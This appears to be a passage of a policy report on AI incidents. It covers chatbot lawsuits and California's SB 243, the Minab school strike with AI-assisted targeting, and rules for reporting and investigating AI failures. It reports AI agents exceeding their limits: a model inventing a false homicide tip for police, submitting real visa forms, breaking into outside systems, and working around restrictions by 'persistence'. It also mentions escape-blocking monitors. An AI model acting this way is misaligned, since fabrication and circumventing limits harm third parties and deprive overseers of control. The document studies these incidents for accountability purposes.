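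*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts five new private complaints that week, alongside eight suits that state attorneys general filed on October 14. The states were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the eight suits make essentially the same argument. Many of the claims resemble those that states had just settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media, so the attorneys general already had a legal theory when they turned to chatbots.

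### California's SB 243

California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, applies to "companion chatbots" that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Garcia testified for the bill at several hearings, according to the office of State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote it. Associations of pediatricians and child psychiatrists supported the bill, while technology and business groups opposed it.

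The law has no legislative findings, the section where legislators often explain why they acted, so the blame story has to come from the committee papers. Padilla told the Assembly committee that the Florida boy's death had made it "evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children", and called companion chatbots "uniquely addictive". The committee's staff blamed sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, and traced it to training that rewards pleasing users over serving their long-term welfare. They added that companies' need to keep users engaged tends to defeat their safeguards. This is a negligence story with a structural element, in which users are not at fault.

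The bill before that committee in July followed the story closely. The text in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the law as enacted, does so much less:

| Subject | Bill in July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging heavier use | Reasonable steps to prevent unpredictable rewards and prompts for more engagement | No such duty |
| Stating that the chatbot is not human | At the start of every conversation and every three hours | When a reasonable person would otherwise be misled; for known minors, always, with a reminder and a suggested break every three hours |
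| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol for responding when a user raises them | A protocol for preventing such content, including referrals to crisis services |
| Annual report to the state | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the operator referred users to crisis services, and its protocols, from July 2027 |
| Independent audits | Regular, with a public summary | None |
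| Lawsuits by injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The same |

The duty to stop encouraging heavier use was closest to the claim of defective design. Without it, an operator can add notices and referrals but leave the product as absorbing as before. The change to the annual report also matters, because counting how often a chatbot raised suicide would have measured the product's behavior. The number of referrals rises both when more users are in distress and when the operator gets better at noticing them.

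Trade groups had objected that the audits were costly and that the definition of a companion chatbot was too broad. Legislators removed the audits and excluded more products, such as productivity tools and some video-game characters, but kept the right to sue, which the groups had warned would punish trivial glitches and encourage confidential settlements. The Raines sued during the same two months that legislators weakened the bill, so a second prominent death did not prevent the concessions. The final votes were 59–1 in the Assembly and 33–3 in the Senate, according to GovBuddy, a legislative tracking site.

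Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243. The vetoed bill would have barred children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. He said it might lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products. SB 243 reserves its strongest duties for users whom the operator "knows" to be minors, which gives operators little reason to find out users' ages. The California Senate Judiciary Committee later analyzed a bill that would make "actual knowledge" the threshold and tighten the limits on sexual material. The "actual knowledge" wording alone would not require anyone to check a user's age.

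Garcia's lawsuit came before SB 243, and Padilla cited the death of Garcia's son, so the story meets the timing test and has a documented link to the bill. It explains the suicide protocol and the protections for minors better than it explains the general notices. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that New York had already enacted similar transparency and safety rules that year, and California had required some bots to identify themselves since 2018.

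### The strike on the Minab school

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 182.

President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was unsure who was responsible, and later promised to accept the Pentagon's findings, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*. By March 11, officials were telling reporters that a preliminary inquiry pointed to American forces and old targeting data. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they considered a common human mistake in wartime. They gave this assessment within two weeks of the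 strike, well before an independent officer had reported.

Later accounts, all based on unnamed officials or unpublished documents, offer three explanations.

WRTV reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, based the Minab strike's coordinates on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Military planners believed the site was part of an Iranian naval base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that they missed a note identifying it as a school.

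Three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", disregarded repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform.

**Over-reliance on AI.** The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In September Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that listed over-reliance on AI as a contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staffing cuts.

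Some headlines reduced that list to a single cause. Erfan (2026) blamed AI in the title of a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but gave all the factors in the text. The French site Developpez.com did the same in *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, whose title attributes the strike to Palantir's AI.

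The three explanations could all be true. An old record could have entered the system, staff could have ignored warnings, and the software could have produced targets faster than anyone could check them. But the remedies differ. Outdated intelligence calls for better databases, while ignored warnings call for discipline or for software that blocks a target until someone has verified it. Over-reliance on the software calls for more reviewers and a slower pace.

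O'Connor reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people work on targets at once and may prepare them well in advance. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to confirm that targets were legitimate. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, was more concerned about whether anyone checks the results afterward. He said AI that only copies existing military work can repeat old errors faster.

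In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. The case supports the claim officials made in March that such mistakes do not require AI, but it does not show that AI made no difference in Minab.

### Palantir, Anthropic and the final human decision

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). If Maven accurately displayed a wrong record and warned that it was old, the company has a good case that the software worked. But a tool can work as designed and still encourage people to approve its recommendations too readily. Outsiders can't settle the question without the unpublished review, and the lack of public evidence is weak grounds for either conclusion.

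Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. The *Times* reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not create targets directly. Trump had already told agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic (Angelo, 2026, *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*). In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

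A supplier may well not know how the military used its model in a particular operation, but without that knowledge it can only describe how the system is supposed to work. The retired general David Petraeus also said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if both men are right, human approval does not favor any of the three explanations, because a person could have approved the target under each. It mainly draws attention to whoever gave the approval, who could become a moral crumple zone if they had only moments to review what the software proposed.

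### An unpublished report and no new rule

The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26, O'Connor reports. The officer who led the independent review submitted a version in April, and lawmakers say Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent (2026). An official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps that needed further study. It is reasonable for such an inquiry to take longer, but the Pentagon could have released partial findings, as the NTSB did two months after the Tempe crash.

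Press coverage through late November describes no new rule on AI targeting resulting from the strike, but it does describe plans to expand the military's use of AI. *A Strike That Changed the Debate*, published on the little-known site Developments Today, says Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered every military branch to adopt Maven by September 2026. It attributes the decision to officials' belief that targeting had improved overall, even counting Minab. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon also announced a new program for AI agents. It adds that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public maps and send anomalies to a human.

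An automatic check of that kind might well have flagged a school. But it would address bad data rather than over-reliance, and it would do little good if staff ignored its alerts too.

### Evidence, courts and legislators

The families in the chatbot cases had the most important evidence, the conversations themselves, from the start. Journalists and legislators could read them long before any trial. The families lacked the companies' internal records of design decisions, which a lawsuit can force a company to disclose. Garcia's settlement ended that disclosure process in her case.

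The Minab families have the opposite problem. They know who died, and Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) describes how its researchers recorded the victims' names and ages from public sources. Satellite images and videos helped reporters identify the United States as responsible. But the evidence about why the strike happened is in military databases and a withheld report. The public has seen it only through leaks, whose sources choose what to disclose.

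American courts are mostly closed to those families. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for negligence, excludes claims arising in a foreign country or from combat in wartime. EconoTimes reports that a UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but the mission cannot award damages. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the *Vincennes* shootdown, and the two governments settled in 1996, nearly eight years after the shootdown. The United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

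Garcia could testify in Sacramento, and both she and Matthew Raine told a US Senate subcommittee about their sons in September 2025. The Minab families have no comparable access to Congress and no vote in American elections. Their case in Congress depends on members who want the Pentagon to release its report. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported such a demand on July 13 in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. More than four months later, O'Connor found that the report was still unpublished.

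## Rules for reporting and investigating AI incidents

Most of what an AI agent does in a developer's own test has no witnesses, so when the agent misbehaves, the developer usually holds all the evidence. Outsiders may find a damaged system or a strange message, but they can't tell which model was responsible, what its operators had told it to do, or when anyone noticed. The company with the logs therefore gives the first account, and others have little to check it against. Cruise shaped the early coverage of its crash by leaving out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, even though that happened on a public street.

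### A false tip in Philadelphia

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran a test in which its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invented tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders. It submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page gave no description of a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

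Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases. In one, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It did so 20 times, and the department processed none of the applications. Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that an early version of another model broke into an outside organization's system during a cybersecurity test in January.

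| Incident (all 2026) | Event | Anthropic detects it | Anthropic tells those affected | Anthropic publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8 | October 9, without naming the department |
| Break-in during a test | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |

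The Philadelphia dates, which come mainly from ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), show three delays. The 72 days from event to detection depended on how closely Anthropic was watching its models. The nine days from detection to notice depended on how quickly it investigated and decided whom to tell. Anthropic published its report two days later, which let the police make their own statement first. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* carried that statement and described Anthropic's report as still to come.

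The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for 72 of them, so the criticism applies much more to its monitoring than to its honesty. The police also had to rely on the company for the detection date. They could find the tip in their own records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives, but nothing in those records showed that an AI had written it.

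Anthropic gave two explanations. It had told Claude never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". It also attributed most of the behavior it disclosed to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Persistence explains the visa applications well but the false tip poorly, since Claude had been free to choose its own task and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a restriction stood in its way. The gap in the instructions explains the tip better, and it supports a negligence story.

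The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact", which appears true. But a spam filter kept the tip from detectives, and the police have not explained why it caught the message. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

An incident from the same summer shows what changes when someone other than the developer has the logs. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise and reported on August 4 that the model had gone beyond it and affected real people and organizations. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and accepted that the model had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The institute was not neutral either, because it had deliberately given the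 model internet access.

### What companies must report, and to whom

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's term for AI, responded to Anthropic's disclosure the same day. It demanded that all AI companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and said this was "not optional". The full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), mentions a memorandum of understanding with the companies but cites no statute and sets no penalty. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

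The task force also described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". "Fraudulent" implies intent, but the statement contains no evidence that anyone at Anthropic meant to deceive the State Department or the police.

The task force later put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. The task force has a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the Pentagon controls the reporting process, it could receive reports about its own use of AI, which would be awkward after an event like the Minab strike.

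In mid-October the federal standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published more detailed guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly address organizations that train or test highly capable agents. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator has set, explicitly or implicitly. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if the operator or an attacker directed it. An incident can meet this definition even if it harms no outsiders.

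The visa applications fit this definition fairly well, because the model was supposed to stay in a practice environment. The false tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had told Claude to carry out tasks on web pages, which arguably includes submitting a form, but inventing evidence in a murder case surely broke an implicit limit. People could disagree about what counts as "significant" in both cases, and the company that ran the test makes the first judgment.

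California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is binding but much narrower. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
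- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's definition but sets a shorter deadline.

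The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or medical devices, will report to national authorities, but the EU has postponed their duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

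| Measure | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House demand | Any incident involving a company's models | Immediately | Federal government and those affected | Expected | None stated |
| Federal guidance | Control incidents; near misses also covered | None binding | NIST, NSA and CISA, plus those affected | Encouraged | None |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Reports exempt from public-records law; anonymized annual summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
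| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by that office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major infrastructure disruption, or breach of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
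| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same harms | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for major infrastructure disruption | National authorities | No duty to publish | Set by national law |

None of the laws with penalties would have required Anthropic to report the false tip, which did not kill or injure anyone. As Booth reported, state laws did not require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach either. The White House demand and the federal guidance are broad enough to cover both incidents, but neither specifies a fine for companies that ignore it.

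The binding deadlines also start only when the company discovers or confirms an incident. If those laws had applied, Anthropic's nine days would have met California's ordinary deadline but missed New York's. Neither law limits the time before detection, which was 72 days in this case, and a company that monitors its models less closely will find fewer incidents to report. The deadline in NHTSA's order on crash reports starts in a similar way, but a car crash usually leaves a wreck and a police record. For AI agents, a reporting deadline needs to be paired with a duty to monitor. The federal guidance includes two monitoring practices, both voluntary.

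The White House demand has the clearest link to a particular incident of any measure in this field, because the task force named Anthropic's disclosure as what prompted it. The guidance had earlier origins. NIST brought together more than 400 people to discuss AI incidents on May 14, months before the Hugging Face breach became public, and it traces that work to an earlier federal directive in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Some of the guidance closely matches the breach. One practice is for developers to verify and strengthen containment before they restart an agent, which OpenAI only partly did in July. But any competent guide to incident response would include something similar.

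### Candor and liability

Under the guidance, developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and analyze the root cause. Hoefer points out that a candid report would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer, because it shows what a company knew and when. Under the Senate's liability bill, a plaintiff would have to prove recklessness, which would make that evidence even more useful. ABC News reports that the Hugging Face breach has already led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. Companies' lawyers therefore have good reason to advise them to write down as little as possible.

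Aviation reduces this conflict by separating the people who collect safety information from those who punish. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles Airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar approach instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' crews.

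Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation incidents. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in reports, and NASA removes their names before sharing them. NASA can't penalize anyone, and the FAA, which can, does not use the reports against the people who filed them unless they involve accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation in some other way, it also waives the penalty as long as the person reported the violation to NASA within ten days and has no recent record of violations.

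A separate program for airlines and manufacturers lets the FAA forgo a civil penalty if a company discloses an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops it immediately and makes a lasting correction. This is the closer model for AI developers, because the party with something to disclose is usually a company.

The NTSB investigates aviation accidents but does not assign guilt. Its reports can't be used in damages suits, but that bar doesn't cover investigators' factual reports, and plaintiffs can demand the underlying records from the company. Aviation rules therefore protect analysis and voluntary admissions of error more than facts.

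AI law could draw the same line. Regulators could agree not to penalize a company for what it reports promptly and fully. Courts would still have access to the company's logs, and the protection would not apply in cases of serious injury or concealment. Cruise would not have qualified, because its first reports left out the most important fact. California's exemption from public-records law is a small step in this direction, but it protects a company from publicity, not penalties.

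Protecting companies can disadvantage the people they harm. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. One of the guidance's ten practices covers coordination with affected parties, but it is voluntary, so victims can't enforce it. A binding duty to notify affected parties would matter most in cases like Philadelphia's, where the police had no other way to learn who wrote the tip. Any promise of leniency should depend on giving that notice.

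### Near misses and early reports

The Dulles crash is the standard example used to argue for collecting reports of near misses. The federal guidance has adopted the idea, defining a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. According to Hoefer, the think tank GovAI recommends extending reporting rules to near misses and encouraging candid, early reports. OpenAI's experience supports both proposals. A report on the unauthorized internet access that its staff saw in late May could have warned other developers and forced someone at OpenAI to decide how serious the behavior was.

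Requiring a report for every near miss could make the important cases hard to find. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a testing environment, ends the task and alerts a human. If each blocked attempt counts as a near miss, a developer running millions of tasks might record a great many. Developers could more usefully report totals, along with the number of tasks run and details of any new type of failure. Even totals can mislead, because a developer with better monitoring will find more near misses, a problem that Tesla's connected cars also created in NHTSA's crash data.

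Early reports are often wrong. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that it had found by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while preparing files for METR, the nonprofit that also examined OpenAI's breach, it found a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, the one from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found no other case as serious. Waiting for the complete search would have delayed the news of the first three by about six weeks. Anthropic was right to publish early, but only because it later corrected the record. Rules that require early reports should also require corrections, and should not punish honest mistakes in the first version.

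Developers could also warn each other separately from filing formal reports. Slides from NIST's May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define information sharing as a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority. A developer could use information sharing to describe a new way for agents to escape, and would not have to admit a violation. This resembles the division between NASA's system and the FAA's.

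### Who should investigate

Even when a company reports an incident, it remains the main source of evidence about itself. In a 2017 lecture, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on the NTSB.

The best recent argument for such a board is the outside review of the Hugging Face breach, which did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its managers' decisions. A board with its own legal powers could set the scope of its investigations, compel testimony and protect employees who cooperate. Voluntary reviews are quicker to arrange, and reviewers such as METR have expertise that a new agency would take years to build. But their access depends on the company's consent, and the company might not invite them back after an unwelcome finding.

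The United States tried something similar for cybersecurity in 2022, when the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board with members from government and industry. In 2024 the board found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service and criticized the company's security culture. This shows that an outside panel can reach a harsh and useful conclusion about a software company. But the board could not subpoena evidence, and the department dismissed its members in January 2025 during another investigation. An AI board would need a statute that gave it subpoena power and made it harder for one administration to close.

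It would also need to be independent of the agencies whose systems AI agents disrupt. In the case of the visa applications, the federal government was the affected party, received the report and demanded a remedy. That arrangement is workable for a minor incident, but it would be a poor one for a serious incident in which an agency's own security had also failed.

### Where AI differs from aviation

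Regulators require airliners to carry flight recorders, and after a crash the operator must notify the NTSB immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. AI developers decide what to log and how long to keep it. Anthropic's missed transcripts show that even a company looking for its own failures may not know where all the relevant records are. An investigator who arrived months later would depend on the company's staff to find them. At a minimum, any AI board therefore needs the law to require developers to keep complete logs and preserve them unaltered after an incident.

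Aircraft designs also last for decades, so a lesson from one crash can protect thousands of later flights, but AI developers replace models within months. The January break-in involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and by the time Anthropic discovered the break-in, the British institute had published results on Mythos 5. The NTSB took about 20 months to finish its Tempe report. In that time, a finding about one model's behavior could become obsolete, although findings about monitoring, test environments and who has authority to stop a run would last longer.

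Unlike air crash investigators, who can't fly a wrecked aircraft again, AI investigators can run a model repeatedly in a copy of the original test, changing one instruction or safeguard at a time. This would help them tell a flaw in the model from a mistake in the setup. It works only if the developer keeps the exact version of the model, its instructions and its tools, so the duty to preserve evidence should cover those as well as the logs.

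The scarcity of comparable events is harder to fix. Airlines fly similar aircraft under common rules, and NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, enough to reveal recurring problems. A false police tip, a set of visa applications and a break-in at Hugging Face have little in common except that an agent exceeded its limits. The models, tools and instructions were different. Investigators can learn a lot from each event, but they can't yet say how often such events happen or whether a new safeguard has made them rarer.
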